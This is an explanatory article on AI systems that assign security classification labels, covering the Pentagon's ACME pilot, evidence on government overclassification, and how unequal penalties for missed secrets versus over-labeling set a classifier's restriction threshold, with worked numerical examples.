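# Asymmetric penalties and over-caution in AI systems that assign sensitivity labels

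## What is a sensitivity label, and how do AI systems assign one?

A sensitivity label is a mark on a document, or on a passage within it, that specifies who may read it. Governments use marks such as Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and many companies have their own scale that starts at Public. People have long assigned these labels by hand, but software now does part of the work. A labeler is an AI system that reads a text, estimates how likely it is to be sensitive, and either assigns a label or recommends one to a person. It can err by leaving a sensitive document unrestricted or by restricting a harmless one. If its makers penalize the first error far more than the second, it will restrict many harmless documents. Some of that restriction may be a correct response to the difference in harm between the two errors, and any restriction beyond that is over-caution.

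The US Defense Department is preparing to test such a system on its own information. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg issued a memorandum on October 5, 2026, ordering an "initial small-scale deployment" of automated security classification within six months. The pilot will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a suite of AI-aided tools from the Air Force, whose top civilian official will run the trial. Feinberg argues that outdated procedures produce wrong classifications, which trap data in separate compartments and delay the release of information to the public.

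The Air Force had made similar complaints in August, in a notice to industry summarized in IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*. According to the notice, hundreds of officials can make the initial decision to classify information, and they work with archaic programs. The results are outdated documentation, high error rates and frequent overclassification, on top of a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. Old software is only part of the explanation, since officials also tend to risk more by marking too little than by marking too much. The Air Force gave vendors one week to show that they had mature technology for the job. Less than six weeks later, Feinberg's memo described ACME as a suite that the Air Force had already created, so it is hard to tell from outside how much of the system exists.

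Josh Wallin, who studies AI at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that the complaints about overclassification are fair and that automation could reduce wrong labels in both directions. Wallin worried mostly about information getting out. AI could mislabel documents faster than people do, and a sensitive one might reach an ally with weak cybersecurity before anyone noticed. An adversary might also infer a secret by combining many individually harmless documents. That possibility is a real reason to restrict some documents that look harmless, which is a problem for any labeler that scores documents one at a time. Wallin also questioned how short the pilot seemed.

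Much about ACME is not public. The Pentagon did not immediately answer Lawrence's question about which AI models the pilot would use, and no error rates had appeared by early December 2026. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (November 24, 2026) describes the aim as making a growing volume of classified material easier to manage. If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions. It is unclear whether it would only record the decisions officials make or make them itself.

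### What the labels mean

Executive Order 13526, the 2009 presidential order on classified information, defines the American classification levels by the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The standard is damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The information must also belong to one of the order's listed categories, such as military plans or intelligence sources, and potential embarrassment to an agency is not a reason to classify it.

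Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information needs protection, and only officials with delegated authority may make it. Derivative classification is marking a new document because it draws on information that is already classified. Suppose an authorized official decides that the range of a certain missile is Secret. An engineer who later repeats the figure in an email must mark that paragraph Secret, without making a new judgment about harm. An AI labeler can do derivative work by comparing the text with decisions already on record, but to make an original decision it has to predict what an adversary could do with the information.

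Officials write their decisions down in classification guides, which list kinds of information and the level each requires. A guide cannot cover every sentence that someone will write. Federal News Network's *Navy explores generative AI to automate security classification* reported a 2024 Navy conference talk by David Broyles of the Center for Naval Analyses, who said that guides tend to state what needs protection without explaining why, and that automatic labeling was still "really hard". Broyles had asked Google's chatbot Bard what satellite information would need protecting, and its answer included reasons as well as categories. For instance, it listed orbital parameters because they could be used to track the satellite. Language models have improved enormously since then, but a better model may not fill the gap in the guides, because the reasons it supplies may not be the ones the official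 had in mind.

A separate system covers controlled unclassified information, which is not secret under the order but which a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. Examples include personal records and certain technical data. Freedom of the Press Foundation, an advocacy group, describes the mark as an administrative handling label. The mark alone does not currently keep a record from the public, because the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives people a right to request federal records, still requires an agency to find an exemption in the statute. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* reported that the Pentagon asked Congress in July 2026 for broad new authority to withhold unclassified records. The foundation reads the request as covering everything with this mark and estimates that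 hundreds of millions of Pentagon records are at stake. If Congress agreed, a needless handling label would do the public far more harm than it does now.

Companies have no such statutory scale, so they choose their own levels. They enforce them with data loss prevention software, which scans files and messages for sensitive content and can encrypt them or stop them from leaving the company. An administrator might write a rule that any file with more than ten payment card numbers gets the label Confidential. Microsoft's Purview, a widely used product, can apply a label automatically or suggest one to the author. Because each company sets its own standard for restriction, an over-labeled file is harder to define than in government.

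### From text to label

A labeler first needs readable text. Paper records have to be scanned and put through optical character recognition, which garbles some words. Designers also have to deal with markings already on the page, because a model can score well by copying a SECRET stamp left on a test document. In *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, a September 2025 report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Gelbard and Hamilton met both problems when they trained models on declassified documents from the Digital National Security Archive.

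Next, a classifier, which is a statistical model that sorts items into groups, turns the text into a score. (This differs from the government sense of "classify", which means to restrict access.) The score is usually a number between 0 and 1 that represents the chance that the document is sensitive. A labeler with several levels produces one score for each. Calibration is how closely these scores match real frequencies. If the scores are well calibrated, about one in five documents with a score of 0.2 will turn out to be sensitive.

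The labeler then compares the score with a threshold and restricts any document that scores above it. With a threshold of 0.5, a document that scores 0.3 stays open. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would restrict the same document without any change to the classifier. Many designs add a middle band of scores for which the system passes the document to a human reviewer instead of deciding, a step called referral. For example, a labeler might leave everything below 0.05 open, restrict everything above 0.6 and refer the rest. A language model that reads a classification guide and answers with a label may have no visible threshold. How readily it restricts documents then depends on its training and instructions, and no single setting controls it.

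The last step is human review, which varies considerably between systems. Reviewers may approve every label, inspect a sample, or see only the documents the system refers to them. Review is less useful if reviewers approve suggestions by habit or never see the documents the labeler did not flag.

American oversight rules have so far dealt mainly with the security of AI systems. In a March 2026 notice, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) at the National Archives forbade agency staff to enter classified or controlled information into AI systems connected to environments that lack the proper accreditation (ISOO, 2026). The notice sets no accuracy standard for systems that assign labels.

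### New documents, old records and single passages

Labelers do three jobs that are easy to confuse. One is labeling new documents as people write them, when the author is available to object and most of the work is derivative. In January 2023, the Air Force hired Polysentry to build software for this, which would tag documents with markings under adjustable government policies, according to The Defense Post's *Polysentry Receives US Air Force AI Data Management Contract* (2023).

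When an old record is reviewed for release, it already has a label, its author has often retired or died, and the reviewer must decide whether the information would still do harm. An agency may withhold information only if it expects release to damage national security and the information falls within the order's categories, as the U.S. Air Force's *General Information* page on declassification explains. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president on declassification, sets out a design in its *PIDB Public Presentation* (2024) that divides this work between software and people. The software would predict certain exemptions without a human reviewer. It would also look for other agencies' information, including unmarked nuclear or intelligence material, so that those agencies could give their views. Other exemptions would always need a human reviewer, with software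 supplying the context. The State Department has trained a model on its reviewers' past decisions and tried it on diplomatic cables from 1997, as ExecutiveGov's *Eric Stein Says State Department Used AI, Machine Learning in Declassification Pilot* reported. ACME's remit covers the whole life cycle of classified information, so it would have to handle old records as well as new ones.

Redaction blacks out individual passages, such as a name or a paragraph, so that the rest of the document can be released. Several agencies are adopting AI to redact documents when they answer FOIA requests. *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026), which summarizes a Washington Post investigation, reports that Customs and Border Protection is acquiring a Google tool, the Interior Department uses one from Microsoft, and the Justice Department uses tools from Veritone.

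The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has published figures from its own pilot, which Robles (2026) reported on November 30 in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches 'radical transparency' website*. According to HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview*, the system processed 13,089 pages in about eight hours and made 148,813 redactions, or about eleven per page. Human analysts approve all its suggestions. In the pages they reviewed by hand, people found no uncovered names, personal addresses or identifying numbers. HHS also reports an error rate below 5 percent but does not specify what the percentage measures. If it is the share of redactions that were wrong, more than 7,000 in this batch could be wrong. HHS does not report a separate count of unnecessary redactions.

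### Missed secrets and over-labeled documents

HHS's figures show why a single error rate is not much use. A missed secret is a sensitive document that the labeler leaves unrestricted, a false negative in the language of statistics. Over-labeling is the restriction of a document that does not meet the standard for restriction, a false positive. Take an invented labeler that reads 10,000 documents, of which 500 are truly sensitive:

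| | Restricted | Left open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 475 | 25 (missed secrets) | 500 |
| Harmless | 950 (over-labeled) | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,425 | 8,575 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of all documents that are sensitive, is 5 percent. Recall, the share of sensitive documents that the labeler restricts, is 95 percent (475 of 500). Precision, the share of restricted documents that are sensitive, is one third (475 of 1,425). Two thirds of the restricted documents are harmless, even though the labeler restricts only one harmless document in ten. About 90 percent of the labeler's decisions are correct. A labeler that restricted nothing would be correct 95 percent of the time but would miss every sensitive document.

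Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If half of the 10,000 documents in an archive are sensitive, and the same labeler has the same recall and restricts the same share of harmless documents as before, it restricts 4,750 sensitive documents and 500 harmless ones. Its precision is now 90 percent. A buyer may therefore learn very little about a labeler's precision on one collection from a supplier's figure for another.

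Real labelers use more than two labels, so a wrong label can be off by one level or by more. The best model that Gelbard and Hamilton tested correctly labeled a little over 70 percent of Top Secret documents and gave the rest a lower label, possibly Secret. Its macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each level and then averages the levels with equal weight, was 0.75. Gelbard and Hamilton caution that the dataset was small and the human labels uncertain.

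Whether the table's 950 over-labeled documents are too many depends on the penalty ratio, which is the penalty for a missed secret divided by the penalty for one over-labeled document. Suppose that a higher threshold would cut over-labeling from 950 documents to 400 but raise the number of missed secrets from 25 to 50. At a penalty ratio of 100, the total penalty is 25 × 100 + 950 = 3,450 units for the present setting and 50 × 100 + 400 = 5,400 for the higher threshold, so the present setting is the better choice despite its over-labeling. At a ratio of 10, the totals are 1,200 and 900, so the present setting is over-cautious. The totals are equal at a ratio of 22.

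Restricting a harmless document is always an error about that document, but it does not necessarily mean the labeler is badly set. The ratio of the penalties alone cannot show whether heavy restriction is a sound response to unequal penalties or over-caution, because a labeler can also restrict too much when its scores are too high. For example, a classifier that gives a score of 0.4 to documents of which only one in twenty is sensitive will restrict too many of them, even if the threshold suits the penalties exactly. Detecting that fault requires knowing which documents are truly sensitive, and for government records the usual evidence is the marks that officials put on them.

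## Why do officials classify too much, and how well is that known?

Officials risk more by marking a document too low than by marking it too high. Critics inside and outside the American government have made this point since the 1950s, and it is the main reason to doubt that every document stamped Secret is sensitive. There is strong evidence that officials lean toward secrecy, but the evidence on how much needless secrecy results is poor, and nobody has measured it across the government.

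### What an official stands to lose

An official may be unsure whether a paragraph should be Secret. If the official wrongly leaves it unmarked, it may travel over an ordinary network, which security staff call a data spill. *Reducing Government Overclassification of National Security Information* (Lin, 2023) explains that just sending information that someone marked too low can be a spill. Agencies routinely punish people for such accidents, and involvement in one can count against a person's security clearance. If the official marks the paragraph needlessly, usually nothing happens. Colleagues rarely review the decision, and the people who could have used the information may never learn that it exists.

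In The Bulwark's *The Practical Perils of Overclassification*, a former intelligence officer recalls disciplining service members who mishandled classified documents, even by accident, but never disciplining anyone for overclassifying. This is one person's account, but it matches what official inquiries have found for decades. In 1956 the Defense Department's Coolidge Committee observed that superiors might severely criticize a subordinate for releasing sensitive information but would rarely do so for over-protecting it. *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (Goitein and Shapiro, 2011), a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, cites that finding along with similar ones from a House subcommittee in 1958 and the 9/11 Commission.

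Some of this caution is reasonable. The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995), which dealt largely with nuclear information, found that incentives favored overclassification and that the possibly irreversible effects of a mistaken release reinforced them. An agency can release a needlessly secret document next year, but it cannot recall a weapon design once it is public. In practice the release tends to come much later, because an agency is unlikely to review a classified document within 25 years unless someone asks for it, as Goitein (2023) told a Senate committee in *Modernizing the Government's Classification System*.

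Lin (2014), in *A Proposal to Reduce Government Overclassification of Information Related to National Security*, argues that Goitein and Shapiro left out a major factor in overclassification, which is that neither officials nor their agencies pay anything for a decision to classify. Economists call something with no price a free good and expect people to overuse it. The government as a whole pays for guards, clearances, secure networks and safes. In his 2023 article, Lin divided the $18.4 billion that the classification system cost in 2017 by that year's 49 million decisions and got about $370 per decision. One more Secret email costs the government far less than that average because the secure network already exists.

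Classifying a document can also save work, because an official who leaves it unclassified must first check that nothing in it is sensitive. The Project on National Security Reform, which studied the system for the Pentagon at Congress's direction, reported that former officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense admitted to classifying nearly all of their drafts and other pre-decisional papers.

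The official's penalty ratio is therefore very different from the country's. Officials face almost no penalty for over-labeling, so their ratio is enormous, and their safest course is to restrict anything that might conceivably be sensitive. The country's ratio may also be high, since a lost secret can get people killed, but needless secrecy does real damage too. The 9/11 Commission concluded that overclassification and excessive compartments had kept agencies from sharing information before the attacks. A restriction that makes sense for an official's career can therefore be over-cautious given its effects on everyone. An AI labeler that copied officials' behavior perfectly would adopt their ratio.

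### The rules on paper

Under Executive Order 13526, officials must not classify information if they have significant doubt about the need to do so. Lin sums up the working attitude as "When in doubt, classify." An AI labeler that followed the order would need a high threshold for classifying, while one that followed the working attitude would need a low one. The order does not define significant doubt, so a designer who wanted to follow it would still have to choose a numerical threshold.

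The order also allows agencies to punish needless classification, and the penalties have grown over the decades. President Nixon's order provided an administrative reprimand for repeated abuse. President Carter's order added suspension without pay, removal and loss of the authority to classify for officials who broke the rules knowingly and willfully. The current order extends such sanctions to officials who overclassify through negligence.

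Agencies do not appear to use these powers. Goitein and Shapiro found no sign that any official had ever lost a job or the authority to classify for overclassifying, and in 2023 Goitein told the Senate that nobody had ever faced serious consequences for it. This is hard to prove, since an agency could reprimand someone without announcing it, but it is plausible because agencies have no regular way to find offenders. The order requires them to inspect their own classified documents, but when ISOO, the oversight office at the National Archives, visited eighteen agencies in fiscal year 2005, seven had no inspection program and another seven had programs that did not include reviewing any classified documents. ISOO can report a violation to the agency's head but cannot punish anyone.

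Training has tended to have the same imbalance. Officials told Goitein and Shapiro that their courses stressed protecting secrets and taught little or nothing about the limits of their authority. That may be improving, as the current order requires training on how to classify information as well as how to protect it. But the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) describes one agency whose course on derivative classification omitted some of the prohibitions in the section of the order that forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment.

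The incentive argument would be stronger if someone had compared offices that punish and reward different things. The closest to this is another anecdote from The Bulwark. During the officer's last year in Afghanistan, the agency rated its deployed staff on their ability to write reports at the lowest possible classification, so that allies could read them. The officer began deliberately writing reports that way. This fits the argument, but the agency also had an obvious military need to share, so the rating may not fully explain the change.

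### Where the estimates come from

Two estimates of overclassification recur in the debate, 50 percent and 90 percent, and Goitein gives the origin of both. Carol Haave, a deputy under secretary of defense, gave the 50 percent figure in testimony to a House subcommittee in August 2004. The 90 percent figure comes from Rodney McDaniel, executive secretary of the National Security Council under President Reagan, who estimated that only a tenth of classification protected legitimate secrets. A 1970 Pentagon task force on scientific secrecy also said the government could "profitably" cut the volume of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90 percent. That figure is not an error rate, because a document can meet the legal standard for secrecy and still be more useful in the open.

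All three estimates are the judgments of experienced people, and none is backed by a random sample of documents that independent reviewers checked against the standard. They are some evidence that the problem is large, but the gap between 50 and 90 percent is not a statistical margin of error. Even a far lower rate would matter. Agencies reported nearly 77 million classification decisions for 2010, so if 10 percent were needless, that year produced more than seven million needless marks.

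Declassification requests provide good evidence that records stay classified longer than necessary, but much weaker evidence that officials were wrong to classify them in the first place. Members of the public can ask an agency to review particular records, and Goitein and Shapiro report that in 92 percent of cases the agency decided that at least some of the material no longer needed protection. But requesters choose the records, and they often choose old ones. A war plan may have been correctly marked Secret in 1961 and become harmless by 2011. A case also counts toward the 92 percent if the agency releases only one page out of a hundred.

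### What the audits measured

Congress tried to get better evidence with the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, which required inspectors general to evaluate how their agencies classify. The Act did not define over-classification. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the inspectors general asked ISOO for a definition, and that ISOO defined it narrowly as classifying information that fails one or more of the executive order's standards.

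By that test, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2013) found many errors at the Justice Department but no indications of "widespread misclassification". It blamed weak implementation of the standards, weak training, and limited distribution of automated marking tools. According to Courthouse News, an FBI official classified a terrorist watch list that was supposed to be public, and told auditors that this followed the practice of another intelligence agency where the official had worked. Habit from the earlier job is enough to explain that mistake, without any fear of punishment or wish to hide something.

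The federation objected that the narrow definition misses the most important cases. The order permits officials to classify certain information but never requires them to, and its categories are broad enough to cover an enormous amount. The Justice Department's legal opinions on waterboarding, for example, concerned intelligence methods and fell within the order's scope. They count as overclassified only under a broader definition that also depends on whether the public should have had a chance to consent. The objection is fair, but the broader definition requires a political judgment on which reasonable reviewers would disagree. Scoring a labeler against the narrow definition would be much easier, but a tester who did so might report a low error rate for a system that withholds much of what the public ought to see.

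The Pentagon's audit drew harsher criticism. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* called it superficial because it mainly examined how officials classify information and paid little attention to whether that information should be classified. A follow-up in December 2016 found that the department had fully implemented two of the thirteen recommendations and partly implemented the other eleven, according to The Black Vault's *Follow up to DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information*. Full compliance would have improved procedure without necessarily reducing how much information was classified.

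The Information Security Oversight Office's (ISOO's) own inspections have the same limitation. In fiscal year 2009, ISOO reviewed documents at fifteen agencies, and at three quarters of those agencies more than half of the documents had discrepancies. In fiscal year 2024, its inspectors examined 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent, or about 55 documents. The most common fault was a missing source list, where the official had written "multiple sources" without saying what they were. Inspectors check whether a document's level is too high or too low, but the 34 percent combines every kind of error. Four of the five agencies mainly used secrets that other agencies had created, so the sample provides little evidence about the departments that produce the most.

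A document with no source list may still be correctly marked Secret, and a perfectly formatted one may be harmless, so the 34 percent figure is not a rate of overclassification. The missing lists still matter because derivative marks are supposed to trace back to an authorized decision. Without the list, neither a person nor a labeler that has to compare new text with old decisions can easily check whether such a decision exists.

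### Why the counting stopped

In fiscal year 2017, the last year with a government-wide count, there were 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026). That is more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one. If an authorized official makes a single decision too broad, thousands of other people may copy the mistake without misjudging anything themselves.

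The totals are less reliable than they look. In an annual report from when it still published these totals, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) called data on derivative decisions "problematic" and said that agencies estimated the number by sampling. It was also unclear what agencies were counting. Lin points out that a decision under the order should concern an item of information, but someone on a secret network may simply mark a whole email. When ISOO visited an agency that had reported creating hundreds of classified documents in 2024, it found that most were email replies or forwards.

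The trend in original decisions is also hard to interpret, although they are fewer and should be easier to count. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) reported that agencies made 39,240 in 2016, the fewest since record-keeping began in 1980, compared with more than 230,000 a year a decade earlier. The group welcomed the fall but cautioned against reading much into it, and the next year's total was almost 50 percent higher. If the long decline was real, incentives alone can't explain it, because the rewards and punishments that Goitein and Shapiro describe did not change much in that decade. Agencies did review their classification guides between 2009 and 2012, cancelling or consolidating 869 of 3,103, and ISOO partly attributed a later drop in original decisions to that review.

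The Information Security Oversight Office has published no government-wide count of classification decisions since the 2017 figures because, as Harper explains, the agencies' data were too poor and inconsistent to be useful. By the time it reported on fiscal year 2018, the office had begun a reform of its data collection that it expected to take several years. Even an exact count would not have shown how much of the secrecy was needless.

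The most recent official reports still treat overclassification as an established problem. ISOO's director described it to the president in August 2025 as one of several "longstanding systemic issues". The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) lists it as a focus of the board's work but doesn't estimate its scale. When congressional auditors set out to measure "classification inflation" in 2013, The Washington Times (2013) called the problem widely understood but unquantified, and that description still fits. Showing that an AI system has cut overclassification by some percentage will therefore require building a baseline first.

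### Other reasons to restrict

Goitein and Shapiro themselves list several explanations besides fear of punishment. Concealment is the most clearly documented. In 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official ordered staff to classify papers on radiation experiments with human subjects if they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case against publishing the Pentagon Papers, wrote in 1989 that those who classify are mainly concerned with embarrassment of one kind or another.

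Officials also use secrecy in rivalries between agencies. Former intelligence officers told the Washington Post that the CIA had raised the classification of some of its most sensitive information so that staff at the National Counterterrorism Center could not see it. Secrecy can also speed up a policy, because fewer people can object. When the FBI wiretapped Martin Luther King Jr., it used a Top Secret mark to reduce the chance that someone would leak the material to him, according to an internal memo. A higher classification also brings status. One general told a secrecy expert that anything below Top Secret was not worth reading, which gives an ambitious author a reason to choose that label.

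Insiders disagree about which motive matters most. Griswold thought it was embarrassment, while McDaniel attributed as much as 90 percent of classification to protecting bureaucratic turf. They cannot both be right, which is a reason to be careful with insiders' estimates of scale too. Trivial cases fit neither theory well. In a 2006 American diplomatic cable, a paragraph about how families in Dagestan celebrate weddings was marked Confidential. An agency once gave the same mark to a memo about its family day because the person who signed it was under cover, although removing the name would have made the memo unclassified. Neither mark gained anyone power or prevented a scandal, so habit and haste are more likely causes, and officials have little reason to slow down when a needless mark has no penalty.

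Vague guidance produces overclassification even when officials are conscientious. A 2005 State Department guide, which Goitein quotes, told staff that it was important to classify information about certain international disputes if its release might "inflame emotions" or otherwise prejudice American interests. Almost any frank remark about a dispute could do that. In 2024 ISOO reviewed nine guides from three agencies and found eight deficient in some way. Three either lacked specific reasons for classification or were not authoritative enough, which left the decision to the user. An official who uses such a guide to classify an email has to make the original judgment again, usually with less knowledge and a strong personal reason to choose secrecy.

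### Secrets that officials miss

Poor guidance also leads people to classify too little. Nextgov's *Pentagon's classification system lacks consistency, IG finds* (2022) reported the Defense Department inspector general's warning that overclassification can deprive people of insight into defense programs and under-classification can expose critical systems to adversaries. The inspector general's top recommendation was that defense agencies account for all their classification guides and review them immediately. Data spills are further evidence that people sometimes mark information too low, since agencies routinely punish them for it.

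There is no good estimate of how often officials classify too little. Underclassification is probably less common than overclassification, because so much pushes officials toward secrecy, but unmarked documents are also harder for inspectors to find. ISOO samples only documents that already carry a classification mark, so it can catch a document marked Secret that should be Top Secret, but not one that should be classified and has no mark at all. A simple correction, such as lowering every label by one level, would therefore be dangerous. Officials are inconsistent as well as biased toward secrecy, and reducing the bias would not make their decisions more consistent.

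### What a machine could inherit

An AI labeler has no career to protect or rival agency to outmaneuver, so it would not conceal a scandal for its own benefit. It could still help conceal one if it learned from documents that officials had marked for that purpose, or if an agency gave it instructions that served the same purpose. The mark alone would not show whether an official had been protecting a source or a reputation.

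Of the causes of overclassification, vague guidance would carry over most directly to AI systems. A language model told by a guide to restrict whatever might "inflame emotions" has to guess what that covers, as the diplomat did, and may apply its guess consistently to millions of documents. That consistency would be an improvement if the guess were right. If the guess were too broad, the model would restrict some harmless documents that now stay open because officials' judgments vary.

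Among the causes of overclassification, automation is best suited to reducing haste, because software can check every paragraph of a long report with little effort. Whether it does so depends on the design. ISOO recommends marking tools that fill in standard classification data for the user, saying they prevent both overclassification and spills. Goitein and Shapiro warned in 2011 that drop-down menus with default settings let officials classify a document in a few clicks without thinking. The same product might fix the missing source lists and also make needless marks easier to apply. Officials would also need some courage to reject a suggested Secret label, since the document could later leak.

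Fear of a spill can still affect an AI labeler, even though it has no clearance to lose. The agency that runs it and the company that sells it would both suffer from a public leak, and they choose the penalties that determine how it behaves.

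## How does an unequal penalty change what a classifier restricts?

The penalties that an agency or vendor chooses affect a labeler mainly through its threshold. If designers mistakenly apply the same penalty both in training and at the threshold, the labeler restricts far more than they intended.

### The threshold rule

A labeler should take whichever action has the lower expected cost, as Elkan explained in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Let *p* be the probability that a document is sensitive. Count one over-labeled document as a cost of 1 unit and one missed secret as a cost of *R* units, so that *R* is the penalty ratio. If the labeler leaves the document open, it misses a secret with probability *p*, and the expected cost is *pR*. If it restricts the document, it over-labels with probability 1 − *p*, and the expected cost is 1 − *p*. Restriction is cheaper when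 *pR* is greater than 1 − *p*, which rearranges to

*p* > 1 / (1 + *R*).

If both errors carry the same penalty, a labeler minimizes its expected penalty by restricting a document when the probability that it is sensitive exceeds 0.5. If the penalty for missing a sensitive document is 99 times the penalty for restricting a harmless one, this threshold falls to 0.01, and at 999 times it falls to 0.001. A labeler can therefore be right to restrict a document that is almost certainly harmless, just as a bank, in Elkan's example, can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Only the ratio of the penalties matters, so doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged.

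The formula also gives the penalty ratio implied by a threshold *t*, which is (1 − *t*)/*t*. A vendor that ships a labeler with a threshold of 0.05 therefore implicitly treats a missed secret as 19 times as bad as an over-labeled document. Security teams already use the same rule to decide which alerts to pass to an analyst. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) sets the penalty for a missed attack at ten times that for a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 0.09.

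Elkan's rule assumes that each error carries a higher penalty than the corresponding correct decision. If over-labeling carries no penalty, restricting everything minimizes the total penalty, however good the classifier is. Officials who face no penalty for marking a document Secret needlessly have nearly the same incentive.

### Ten thousand documents at three penalty ratios

Suppose 200 of an agency's 10,000 documents are sensitive, and a classifier sorts the collection into three groups. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, so each group's score equals the share of its documents that are sensitive.

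| Score | Documents | Sensitive | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 250 | 150 | 100 |
| 0.04 | 1,000 | 40 | 960 |
| about 0.00114 | 8,750 | 10 | 8,740 |

The labeler can restrict nothing, the top group, the top two groups or everything. The total cost of each policy depends on *R*:

| Restricted | Over-labeled | Missed secrets | Cost at *R* = 1 | Cost at *R* = 99 | Cost at *R* = 999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
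| Nothing | 0 | 200 | 200 | 19,800 | 199,800 |
| Top group | 100 | 50 | **150** | 5,050 | 50,050 |
| Top two groups | 1,060 | 10 | 1,070 | **2,050** | 11,050 |
| Everything | 9,800 | 0 | 9,800 | 9,800 | **9,800** |

The policy that the threshold rule selects has the lowest total penalty in each column. At a ratio of 99, the labeler restricts the middle group even though 24 of every 25 documents in it are harmless. Leaving the group open would miss 40 secrets at 99 units each, for a total penalty of 3,960, while restricting it carries a penalty of 960.

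About 85 percent of the documents restricted at that setting would be harmless. That is within the range of insiders' estimates for government overclassification, even though this labeler is making the best possible decisions for its penalties and scores. A high share of harmless documents among the restricted ones is therefore weak evidence of over-caution. To judge that, an auditor would also need to know the penalty ratio and whether the scores were accurate.

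At a ratio of 999, the classifier contributes nothing, because the agency could restrict all 10,000 documents without reading them and get the same result. A better classifier could change that under the same penalties. If it could pick out 8,000 documents from the bottom group with only one secret among them, the labeler could leave those 8,000 open. Over-labeling would fall from 9,800 documents to 1,801, and the total penalty from 9,800 units to 2,800.

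In this example, a rough estimate of *R* can be enough. Restricting the middle group becomes worthwhile at a ratio of 24, and restricting the bottom group at 874, so two officials who put the ratio at 50 and 500 would want the same documents restricted. Real scores are spread more evenly, and a change in *R* would usually change whether some documents are restricted, but designers can count how many before they argue about what *R* should be.

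### Is the ratio right?

The decisions follow from the penalties, so anyone who objects to the 1,060 over-labeled documents has to dispute the penalties. Lawyers have tried to put figures on a similar choice, which they face before handing documents to the other side in a lawsuit. They withhold documents protected by legal privilege, such as confidential advice to a client. *When is it Rational to Review for Privilege?*, by Oard, Vinjumur and Sebastiani, gives the example of a law firm that estimates a 2 percent chance that disclosing one privileged document will lead to a $100,000 settlement, so each such error costs $2,000 on average.

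In their example, wrongly withholding a document costs more than wrongly releasing one. The firm can withhold a few extra documents without consequence, but if it withholds 4 percent too many, the other side may challenge the whole review, and the firm may prefer to settle for the same $100,000. With 500 privileged documents, that limit is 20 mistakes, or $5,000 each. The penalty ratio is then 0.4, and the rule gives a threshold of about 0.71. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the ratio depends on whether someone can punish over-withholding. A lawyer's opponent wants the documents and can go to a judge, but usually no one challenges a needless Secret mark.

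A single ratio may also be too crude for a whole collection. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraud costs the bank the full payment, while refusing an honest customer costs $20 in annoyance whatever the amount. The bank also earns 2 percent on honest payments and gains $20 from stopping a fraud. It should therefore refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 40 percent, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4 percent. Similarly, a labeler could use a much lower threshold for weapon designs than for staff telephone numbers.

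The simple formula leaves out the burden of correct restrictions, since even a document that really is secret requires secure storage and becomes harder to access. Suppose this burden adds a penalty of 4 units to every restriction, so that restricting a harmless document carries a penalty of 5 instead of 1, while missing a secret still carries 99. Elkan's general formula then gives a threshold of 0.05 instead of 0.01, and the labeler should leave the middle group open. Elkan warns that people easily measure costs from inconsistent starting points. For instance, a well-known set of loan data assigns no cost to turning down a bad customer but a loss to turning down a good one, although the bank's cash position is the same in both cases.

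The totals in the table also assume that the 9,000th over-labeled document does as much damage as the first. It might do more, because people may work around a few missing files but be unable to do their jobs when nearly everything is restricted, and they may stop taking the labels seriously. If over-labeling *n* documents does *n*²/1,000 units of damage in total, then 1,000 of them still do 1,000 units, but 9,800 do about 96,000. Even at a ratio of 999, restricting everything is then much worse than restricting the top two groups, which does about 11,100 units of damage.

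The total harm from missed secrets may also differ from the sum of the individual harms. If ten open documents contain the same secret, the first leak does most of the harm. Fragments that look harmless do harm only in combination. When harms interact like this, designers have to compare whole policies, as in the table, but with a more realistic formula for the total.

### Counting the penalty twice

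So far the penalty has affected only the threshold. Designers can also build it into training by weighting each sensitive example 99 times as heavily as a harmless one. The 40 sensitive documents in the middle group then count as 3,960, against 960 harmless ones, so the classifier learns to give the group a score of 3,960/4,920, or about 0.80, even though only 4 percent of the group's documents are sensitive.

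The odds that an item is sensitive are the probability that it is sensitive divided by the probability that it is not. Weighting sensitive examples by 99 multiplies these odds by 99 in every score, provided the classifier is flexible enough to fit the weighted data.

| Share that is sensitive | Score after weighting by 99 | Score after balancing the classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.993 | 0.987 |
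| 0.04 | 0.805 | 0.671 |
| about 0.00114 | 0.102 | 0.053 |

These weighted scores can't be used as probabilities, but the labeler still makes the right decisions if it compares them with 0.5. It restricts the top two groups, exactly as it would with accurate probabilities and a threshold of 0.01.

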